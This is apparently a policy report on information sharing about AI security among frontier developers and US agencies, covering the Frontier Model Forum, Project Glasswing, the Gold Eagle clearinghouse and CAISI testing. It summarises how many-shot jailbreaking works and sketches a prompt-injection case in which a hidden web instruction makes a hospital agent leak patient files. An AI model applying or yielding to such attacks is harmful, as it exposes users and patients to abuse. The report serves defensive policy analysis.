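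What companies receive in return for sharing appears to matter a great deal. A bank that might be attacked next can use another bank's warning within hours, and a defence contractor that signs up for the NSA's filter is protected the same day. Automated Indicator Sharing is also fast, but it has sent participants large numbers of items that they struggled to sort. Warnings also need to be relevant to the recipient, since a hospital has little use for one about an attack on oil pipelines, however quickly it arrives.

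Small groups work better for sensitive subjects because members can see who contributes and who reveals too much. In Gordon and colleagues' model, two companies fail to share even though each knows exactly what the other is doing, but they make the choice only once. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so other banks may stop calling one that keeps taking information without giving any. This threat weakens as a group grows, which could explain why eight banks wanted their own centre while staying in FS-ISAC.

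Finance has trusted groups, fast warnings, pressure from regulators and plenty of money to pay analysts, and the effects of these conditions are hard to separate. A new group that copied only finance's size might not be as successful.

### How is frontier AI different?

Very few companies develop frontier AI, which should make it easier to build trust and notice free riders. The small number also makes it harder to report anonymously. Other members have little chance of guessing which of five thousand banks sent an unnamed report, but rivals may be able to identify one of six AI developers if it describes an attack on a model with unusual features.

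Rivalry doesn't seem to prevent companies from sharing attack indicators. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell cloud computing but still joined CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. When one of them reveals a hacker's network address, the others become safer, but their products don't otherwise improve. Similarly, AI developers can share information about attempts to steal model weights without doing much to improve their rivals' products.

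Capability findings are different because they can contain trade secrets that help a rival build a better product. Neither economic model accounts for this effect. Gordon and colleagues assume shared knowledge only reduces the chance of a break-in, and Gal-Or and Ghose assume it affects customers' trust and the cost of security. Helping a rival catch up would increase the loss from a leak and could outweigh any benefit from weaker price competition.

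It is also unclear how customers would react if developers shared more about flaws in their models. A company choosing an AI agent might be reassured that its supplier exchanges information about safeguard bypasses with competitors. Or it might learn for the first time how many bypasses there are and delay buying any agent. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms would share some information in the first case and none in the second.

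The people who need a warning may also have nothing to give in return. Banks warn one another partly because each expects to need help later. In the industrial controller case, a developer's finding would mostly benefit waterworks, which are unlikely to discover anything about frontier models that would help the developer in return. A club of AI companies that relied on mutual benefit could therefore work well for its members and still leave the waterworks without a warning.

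## What do developers share through arrangements they run themselves?

Six large AI developers have had their own agreement to exchange safety information since March 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The companies didn't have to wait for Congress or an agency to set up either arrangement, but they also decide what to share and with whom.

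### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders wanted it to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. The members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025, after their lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

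Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories. "Vulnerabilities" include safeguard bypasses and data poisoning. "Threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and traces of the people responsible. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

These categories correspond to flaws, attack indicators and capability findings. None is meant for internal security details or accounts of incidents. A member could share an intruder's network address as a threat, but a report of an agent deleting a hospital's records, with no attacker involved, would be harder to fit into any category. This is a little odd, because the Forum says voluntary channels are the best place to discuss near-misses.

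The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. Suppose OpenAI tells Google about a bypass that gets a model to write malware. Google may try it on its own model, generate similar examples to train the model to refuse them, improve its filters, and watch for users who attempt it. It may also use the bypass in safety research or in planning for incidents. Google is not allowed to use what it learned to make its model better at programming.

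A rule like this is hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they've learned about a rival's filters. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law. But it doesn't appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The members' lawyers may also be unsure what the law allows. In June 2026, more than a year after the signing, the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can tell each other under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

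### How a safeguard bypass reaches another company

No public document traces a bypass from its discovery, through the Forum, to a fix by another member. The closest is the 2025 announcement, which mentions that the Forum had helped notify researchers at other members about several bypasses Anthropic published.

The Forum doesn't name them, but many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, would fit. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI answers dangerous questions, then adds the question they want answered. With enough examples, the model tends to answer that one too. Anthropic found that the method also worked on other companies' models and told other developers about it before publishing. It cut the method's success rate in one test from 61 to 2 percent by checking and altering prompts before they reached its own model. What the other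 developers did with the warning isn't public.

The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 is better documented. Amazon found the bypass and reported it to Anthropic, which blocked it. Both companies belong to the Forum, but the published accounts describe Amazon telling Anthropic directly and don't mention the Forum. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it would have had good reason to report the bypass even without the agreement.

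In their dispute over that bypass, Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging its severity. Anthropic then published a draft 0-to-4 scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026). The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A bypass that got a model to find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have scored high. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

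The Forum has since released its own version, the *FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which has four very similar measures. The announcement quoted praise from executives at all six members except Meta. The Forum is still testing whether different people give the same bypass similar ratings. Even if they do, a developer rating a bypass of its own model will have a reason to prefer a low score.

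Outside researchers find many bypasses, but their reports may not reach anyone beyond the first company they tell. Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has reported bypasses himself, and Gleave, who runs the testing group FAR.AI, describe the problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay for bypasses that produce help with biological or chemical weapons, but researchers must first sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The first developer could pass the warning on through the Forum, but the researcher couldn't tell whether it had. Anthropic's newer programme, which covers bypasses that produce help with hacking in Fable 5, explicitly lets people tell other affected companies.

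### What did the first year achieve?

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of bypasses, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Members had also used the channel to develop test questions and guidance for requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was claiming that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

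The Frontier Model Forum's progress report gave no example of an improvement and no figures for how many items members had shared, how many members had contributed, or how quickly anyone had acted on a warning. The Forum's *Publications* page listed no further progress report as of September 2026. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for information about how much members used the channel, and there appears to be no independent review of the channel.

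The Forum isn't a neutral judge of its own results, since all six of its board members work for member companies (*Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). Its claims could well be true, because companies have little reason to continue an arrangement that wastes their engineers' time. But its public statements would read the same if five companies contributed almost nothing and the sixth did all the work. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing looks worse mainly because an inspector general counted its participants and published the numbers. The Forum could publish yearly totals without helping an attacker or revealing which company had the most flaws.

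It is also a small organisation. Its revenue for all its work was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, about what CISA's service costs every three months. That may be enough for six companies whose staff already know each other, but probably not for analysing a large volume of reports.

### Sharing information about distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is detecting distillation. In April 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help one another detect Chinese competitors copying their models this way. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

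Distillation is hard for one company to recognise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copiers especially want a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer. They may ask for the working directly, give the model someone else's reasoning to correct, or have it mark answers and explain the marks. A teacher might make any of these requests, but if three developers each find accounts on the same network making thousands of them, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

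Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Nobody has published how many accounts other developers closed as a result.

Developers have a security reason to cooperate, because a copied model can acquire the original's hacking ability without its safeguards. They also have a financial reason. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials had estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. This case shows that rivals will share attack indicators when they all lose money to the same people. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would report an embarrassing failure that only it knows about.

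The commercial motive could also cause legal trouble. The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security, but companies that together shut out the same cheaper competitors also protect their own prices. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

### Who is outside the agreement?

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies for handling severe risks from their models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the other six are xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers are also outside the Forum, and its members seem unlikely to send them safeguard bypasses that haven't been fixed.

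xAI is probably the most important American developer outside the Forum. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company about a bypass that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A bypass like that may work on several companies' models, so the Forum's members had reason to want to know about it, and xAI might have acted faster on a warning from another developer. To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or run frontier models, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with frontier developers that had not yet joined, and in May it was still working on this.

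Governments are also outside the Forum's arrangement. When the Forum explained the arrangement at a NIST workshop in May 2026, it said it was still exploring sharing with governments. Most members have separate channels to CAISI or other agencies. If Microsoft uses the Forum to warn Meta about a new bypass, CAISI will hear about it only if one of the two companies decides to tell it.

### Project Glasswing

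Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to find such flaws before other developers' models gave attackers the same ability.

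Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About forty other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source software security groups.

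When Microsoft runs the model on Windows and finds a flaw, its own engineers can repair it without telling anyone else. When Anthropic finds a flaw in open-source software, human experts first check that it is real. The company then reports it privately to the maintainers and normally gives them 90 days before publishing anything. For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic has also published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company had the report when it said it did.

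The second route depends on how fast maintainers can work. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found with the model were still unfixed. The checking helps volunteer maintainers by screening out false alarms, but someone still has to write and test a repair for each flaw.

The government's role in the programme was less clear. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and UK AISI tested the model. Later in April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview but that CISA didn't have access. If so, the NSA, which spies as well as defends, had the model before CISA, which is responsible for warning waterworks and hospitals. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the government decided this. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access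 to future models that significantly advance capabilities.

### Is it a problem that companies decide?

Glasswing's partners could start looking for software flaws in April, eight weeks before President Trump ordered a government clearinghouse for such flaws. Companies may also have been more willing to take part because they could keep flaws in their own code private. When one company controls the software, involving an agency probably would not have sped up the repair.

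But Anthropic decided which companies would get the head start, and some of them were its investors and suppliers. The named partners were mostly large technology and security companies that could already afford good defences. In the industrial controller case, a waterworks would benefit only if the controller's manufacturer had access or someone else checked the manufacturer's products. Kertai and Castro, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, want the government to extend this kind of defence to water, energy, transport and healthcare. They propose a one-time $500 million fund to match what others spend on using frontier models to find and fix flaws.

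Officials also need information they can't get from individual repairs, such as how quickly models are getting better at finding flaws. Meserole told Congress that the hacking ability of the 2026 models followed a trend visible for nearly two years and shouldn't have surprised anyone, but that policymakers had known relatively little about the trend. The Forum's members had signed an agreement to discuss such capabilities a year before Mythos Preview appeared. Much of the evidence was public, so officials could have followed it themselves, but they might have had earlier warning from a channel that included them.

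In September 2026 The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Later reports said it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. They based the plan on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The AI plan involves no government oversight, and the companies haven't said what the new body could do to a developer that chose not to report an incident.

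## What channels have been opened between AI developers and cybersecurity agencies?

The Frontier Model Forum's members can warn one another without telling the government, so agencies that want the same warnings need their own channels. The US government has announced several such channels since January 2025. Officials have confirmed that one, a clearinghouse for software flaws, is receiving reports, but they haven't said which companies send them.

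| Arrangement | Lead agency | What it handles | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI playbook (January 2025) | CISA | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Published; amount of use unknown |
| AI Security Center (September 2023) | NSA | Security advice and threat intelligence | Open under a new name |
| AI-ISAC (planned in July 2025) | Department of Homeland Security | Threats to AI systems | Under discussion in February 2026 |
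| ANCHOR-CI (2026) | CISA | Joint planning and advice | Successor to CIPAC |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse (July 2026) | Treasury | Software flaws, especially those AI finds | Receiving reports |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Director of National Intelligence | Policy, including how companies report breaches | Recommendations due around February 2027 |

### CISA's AI playbook

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office. It explains how a company can voluntarily report an attack on an AI system or a security flaw in one. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cisco, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*.

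The playbook came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where company analysts already worked with officials. Much of it drew on two exercises in 2024, one hosted by Microsoft and the other by Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The Scale AI exercise simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. A Cisco executive told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and judge whether they would use information as the companies expected.

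Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes a hospital's AI agent leak patient files. Following the checklist for reports, the developer would describe the attack, how it was detected and how certain the facts are. It would list the attacker's network addresses, the model and its version, and the outside systems the agent could reach. It would also estimate how many people were affected and describe any fix. It would attach the malicious instruction and the model's response, which another developer could use to test its own agents.

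Some questions, such as those about the model's architecture and training data, involve trade secrets. But CISA accepts incomplete reports, so a developer can skip those questions and still send a useful warning.

A company can email its report to the collaborative or use an encrypted web form. To report a working exploit for a flaw that isn't public, it should use CISA's separate vulnerability page. CISA's analysts check the report, remove identifying details and add information from other sources. They may pass the result to other companies, federal and state agencies, or foreign partners, depending on the colour marking the company has chosen. They can also notify victims or help to disrupt the attacker's computers.

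The playbook relies on the 2015 Act for legal protection and adds none. It confirms that the Act covers AI information only if the information counts as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure, but it does not settle which doubtful cases qualify. It also excludes AI safety topics, including risks to human life, health, property and the environment. A developer could use the playbook to report the hijacked hospital agent, but not a bypass that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon.

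CISA's director, Jen Easterly, and other top officials left within a week of publication. Scale AI's head of security said his company would keep sharing even if the new administration dismantled the programme. Other companies may have done the same, but they would have had to get to know new officials. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials by mid-2026. The agency still had no Senate-confirmed leader at that point.

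CISA doesn't appear to have published how many AI reports it has received through the playbook or what it did with them. The contributors' names show that the largest developers helped design the process, but not that they use it.

### The NSA's work with developers

The NSA's AI Security Center can give developers intelligence about the foreign services trying to steal from them, which CISA usually can't. Much of the center's visible work is public advice that developers can use without sharing any information themselves. In April 2024, for example, it joined CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries in publishing guidance on running AI systems securely, including how to protect model weights.

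A June 2026 national security memo gave national security agencies until October to create a partnership with frontier AI companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The agencies and companies would share threat intelligence, attack AI systems together to find weaknesses, and work on securing the most advanced ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for something similar in 2025.

It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline. The lack of public detail is weaker evidence that they missed it than it would be for CISA, because a successful exchange of classified intelligence would leave few public traces. For example, if the NSA warned a developer that a foreign service had recruited one of its engineers, neither would want to announce it.

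Developers would still have to agree with the NSA on how it may use the information they share. A company that describes how it guards its model weights will probably want a promise that the NSA won't pass the description to the Pentagon's purchasing staff. The 2015 Act wouldn't fully guarantee that, because a general description of defences may fall outside its definitions.

### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to establish it with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates federal cyber policy. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

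A single center for AI could connect companies that rarely talk to each other. If criminals hijack a bank's AI agent, the banking ISAC will warn other banks, but the same trick might work on a power company's agent or reveal a flaw that only the model's developer can fix. But the bank would then have two ISACs to inform during an emergency, as well as its regulators.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the AI information-sharing center was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue". In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he describes a draft memo with several options and gives no launch date. He said officials wanted to find the right balance between government and industry leadership and avoid copying what companies already had. By then, the members of the Frontier Model Forum had been exchanging similar information for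 almost a year.

Who leads the center matters to developers because, if the government runs it, its files may become federal records that people can request under FOIA. Companies can keep more control over the files if they run the center themselves, but officials will then hear only what members decide to pass on. A company-led center would also have to admit developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI, to add much to what the Forum already does.

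There is little sign that the AI-ISAC has opened since. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, published by the law firm Wiley Rein in September 2026, surveys federal, state and industry programmes for sharing AI-discovered flaws and does not mention an AI-ISAC. This is only weak evidence, because the survey was about software flaws and an ISAC would handle many other threats.

### CIPAC and its replacement

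Developers sometimes need joint planning meetings with officials and infrastructure companies. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) made this easier by exempting such meetings from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law generally requires agencies to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep records that the public can inspect.

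In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC, whose meetings were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. If CISA now wanted six AI developers and a group of water utilities to recommend a plan for models that can break into industrial controllers, its lawyers might worry that the group counts as an advisory committee under the Act. CISA could close parts of the meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, but it would have to justify the closure and wait out the notice period.

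The end of CIPAC should have had less effect on ordinary warnings. The open-meeting law concerns groups that give the government collective advice, so an engineer can still email CISA an attacker's address. Officials can also ask each developer for its own opinion. But they no longer have an easy way to bring competitors and utilities together to discuss a problem and agree on recommendations.

There is a dispute over whether ANCHOR-CI, which replaced CIPAC in 2026, protects candid discussion. The Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory committee from the open-meeting law, as the department did for CIPAC. A developer's lawyer would therefore look for the same exemption in ANCHOR-CI's rules. A promise by officials to be discreet would give less protection, because it wouldn't bind a court or a later secretary.

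Some critics of the replacement may be asking for more than CIPAC provided. CIPAC didn't exempt an agency's records from FOIA, and it gave companies no general protection from lawsuits or antitrust law. A developer that disclosed a bad test result at a CIPAC meeting relied on other laws to keep the written version confidential.

The new framework could suit AI developers better in one respect. Andersen told reporters in February 2026 that CIPAC had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and that its structure left some infrastructure operators without a clear place. He said its successor would let CISA convene working groups on particular subjects, such as undersea cables. CISA could convene one on attacks on AI agents, which affect many industries at once. But frontier developers would presumably want the protections settled before they described their own failures to such a group.

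### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws so that organisations don't waste effort scanning the same program. It also finds and verifies flaws, decides which repairs are most urgent, and helps distribute them. If a developer, a bank and a federal laboratory all found the same flaw, the clearinghouse could merge their reports before they reached the volunteer who maintains the program.

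AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the next day that voluntary participation would put the banking system at risk, and that an earlier draft had been stronger. Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the 90-day deadline, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

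The order gives developers few assurances about the information they submit to the clearinghouse. Its separate scheme for testing unreleased models calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against insiders, but the paragraph on the clearinghouse includes none of these. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer would therefore need a contract or a statute to protect what it submits.

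The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes it as a group through which AI developers and essential services can share information about flaws and avoid duplicating work. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and ranking flaws, using existing authorities and resources.

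### Who belongs to Gold Eagle?

Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials refused to name the participating companies when they launched the clearinghouse. They described the participants only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Anthropic has said it would take part, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were involved. No full list of members appears to be public.

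Some organizations have good reasons to keep their names private. A small utility, for example, might not want hackers to know that it has just submitted a list of flaws. This concern is weaker for the largest AI developers, because attackers already know about them and they often announce their partnerships. Naming them would let outsiders see whether an important developer was missing.

Gold Eagle's results are also hard to assess, because the government doesn't seem to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has received, how many were new, or how many it has helped repair. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's paper on the Fable 5 bypass, wanted the Treasury to record a baseline at the start so people could later judge whether the clearinghouse had helped.

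### How does a flaw get from a developer to a repair?

Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA already uses VINCE for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. According to the law firm K&L Gates in National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports, uses AI to sort them, and sends selected ones to VINCE. The center then contacts the company or volunteers responsible for the software.

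Official and press accounts differ on how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle within VINCE, while ExecutiveGov reports that CISA described it in August as an additional reporting channel. CISA told people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosures. A developer would apparently report the flaw in the industrial controller through Gold Eagle if its model found it and through VINCE if an engineer found it by hand, though both reports could reach the same analysts.

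There may be too few of those analysts. Moussouris said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the funding for enough staff. AI can sort thousands of reports quickly, but somebody still has to persuade a manufacturer to fix a product, or explain to a water utility what to do if it can't install the fix.

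A developer can avoid this queue by going straight to the manufacturer, as most people who find flaws probably will. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Chainguard started its own coordination programme, Athena, so he has a competing interest. But his description fits the controller case, because the government can help find the utilities that need the manufacturer's fix.

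Developers can also take part in industry programmes such as Akrites, which the Linux Foundation created with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat started. A developer could be very open with these groups and still send little to the Treasury.

### What protects a report to Gold Eagle?

Carnegie Mellon's role may reassure some companies. Its institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center is a federally funded research and development center, an independent organisation that does specialised work for the government. The institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. K&L Gates considers this a good structure for handling confidential information about flaws.

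The institute's history and funding could worry others. In 2003, a security company accused the institute's CERT center of passing the company's reports to potential competitors. The Pentagon sponsors the institute, which might matter to Anthropic while the Pentagon treats the company as a supply chain risk. VINCE lets people submit some reports anonymously, but a very unusual finding could still reveal which developer's model made it.

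A collection of unrepaired flaws is also a target for hackers. At the launch, officials were still creating a way to share details of the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Later that month, K&L Gates found no published guidance on confidentiality, so companies were being asked to contribute before they could read the confidentiality rules.

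One CISA policy may reassure developers that fear the government will keep a flaw secret to use it for spying. CISA says in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* that reports it collects under its disclosure policy don't go through the vulnerabilities equities process, in which a board decides whether to keep flaws secret. The board therefore wouldn't vote on a controller flaw that a developer reported this way. The NSA could still learn of the flaw, and it isn't clear that the same rule covers everything Gold Eagle receives. A developer could ask the Treasury to confirm in writing that it does.

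Gold Eagle depends heavily on the 2015 Act for protection from lawsuits and public-records requests. A senior White House official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed.

Gold Eagle mostly asks developers for information they have little reason to hide. A company isn't embarrassed when its model finds a flaw in somebody else's industrial controller, and the discovery may even advertise the model's skill. Developers could therefore cooperate fully with Gold Eagle while withholding information about bypasses, weak internal security and their own agents' mistakes, because the order didn't direct the clearinghouse to collect it.

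### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

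The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups. It is also supposed to consider how existing powers could improve the response to AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Its 120 days would end around early February 2027. It has no announced system for receiving confidential reports, so it isn't yet a sharing channel.

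Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is strange because the task force will review how companies report breaches and hacks, and CISA runs the 2015 Act's sharing channel. The task force could still consult CISA's staff, but none of its named leaders are from the agency.

The task force's membership may also make developers cautious, because Ferguson's agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If one of those companies told the task force about a failed safeguard, its lawyers would want to know whether Ferguson could pass the information to his investigators. A rule barring investigators from using such disclosures would help, and the task force could recommend one. Until then, companies can give the task force general advice about reporting without describing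 particular failures.

### Have changes of lead agency discouraged sharing?

In January 2025, a developer with an AI security problem could follow a CISA procedure that it might have helped write. Less than two years later, a company's security team would have reason to be unsure which agency to contact first. The Treasury was leading work on AI-discovered flaws, the NSA's director was deciding which models counted as covered frontier models, and the Director of National Intelligence was reviewing how companies report breaches.

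Each new channel takes time and effort, even if it works well. Lawyers have to read its terms, and engineers have to check that its systems are secure. They also have to get to know the officials. People who worked on the playbook told Axios it had taken three and a half years to build enough trust to share confidential information safely. Moussouris says the Treasury has neither CISA's working relationships nor experience of coordinating repairs. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wants the government to rebuild CISA instead of recreating its work elsewhere.

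Changes of leadership can also make existing agreements look less secure. In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements but had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its AI order, according to an Axios source. The order didn't mention CAISI. A developer that had just signed might have wondered how long its agreement would matter.

However, the Treasury's new role didn't close CISA's channels. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, and developers can still send reports directly to CISA. The Treasury also has some advantages. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model, and Bessent told senators he had been in touch with all the large AI developers. A chief executive may find it easier to call a cabinet secretary about an urgent threat than to send a report to a CISA mailbox, but the call won't help much if nobody at the Treasury can analyse the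 flaw.

The loss of experienced staff at CISA is more likely to have discouraged sharing than the change of lead agency alone, because a developer can easily switch to a new point of contact but can't quickly replace an official who understands its models and has kept its information confidential before. Both changes happened at about the same time as lapses in the 2015 Act and the dispute over Fable 5, so their effects would be hard to separate even with good data.

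No public data show that developers sent fewer or less detailed reports after any of these changes. CISA's totals wouldn't settle the question, because a fall could mean that companies had started reporting to the Treasury instead. To settle it, the agencies would need to publish combined figures, with duplicates removed, and show how long it took somebody to act on each report.

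## What do developers reveal when governments test their models before release?

Pre-release testing lets officials try a model themselves, whereas most government channels depend on the company to describe its own problem. By May 2026, five large American developers had agreed to such testing. The tests show officials a good deal about what a model can do, but much less about how the company built it or which models it keeps for its own use.

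### How does a test work?

Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a new model can break into the industrial controller. The developer gives CAISI's testers access to the model, which usually runs on the company's own computers. The testers set up a controller on an isolated network, tell the model to take it over, and run the test many times.

If the model refuses, the testers learn something about its safeguards but nothing about its ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If such a version succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and the ordinary version refuses every time, only the refusals protect the waterworks, and the testers can then concentrate on getting past them.

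Testers may also see a model before it is finished. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for release. Early copies give testers more time, but they may have to repeat their tests if the finished model is more capable.

The company receives the results and can fix what the testers found. Other agencies may also learn the results. NIST says evaluators from across the government can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The NSA was a member when the government created the taskforce in 2024, so a developer that prefers CAISI because it is civilian may still be dealing with an intelligence agency.

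Testers can measure what a model does without learning how the developer trained it, and they can use it remotely without holding the weights. Tests on classified networks could be an exception, because these networks can't normally connect to a developer's computers and somebody may have to install a copy of the model inside them. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST didn't explain in its announcement who would control the copy.

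### From two agreements to five

Leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the British institute pre-release access.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The US institute was to receive their major new models before and after public release. That December, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best other model.

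On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It didn't say how many evaluations took place before release, how long the testers had, or how often a company changed a model because of the testers' findings.

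*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. That claim leaves out Meta, which CAISI's announcement didn't mention.

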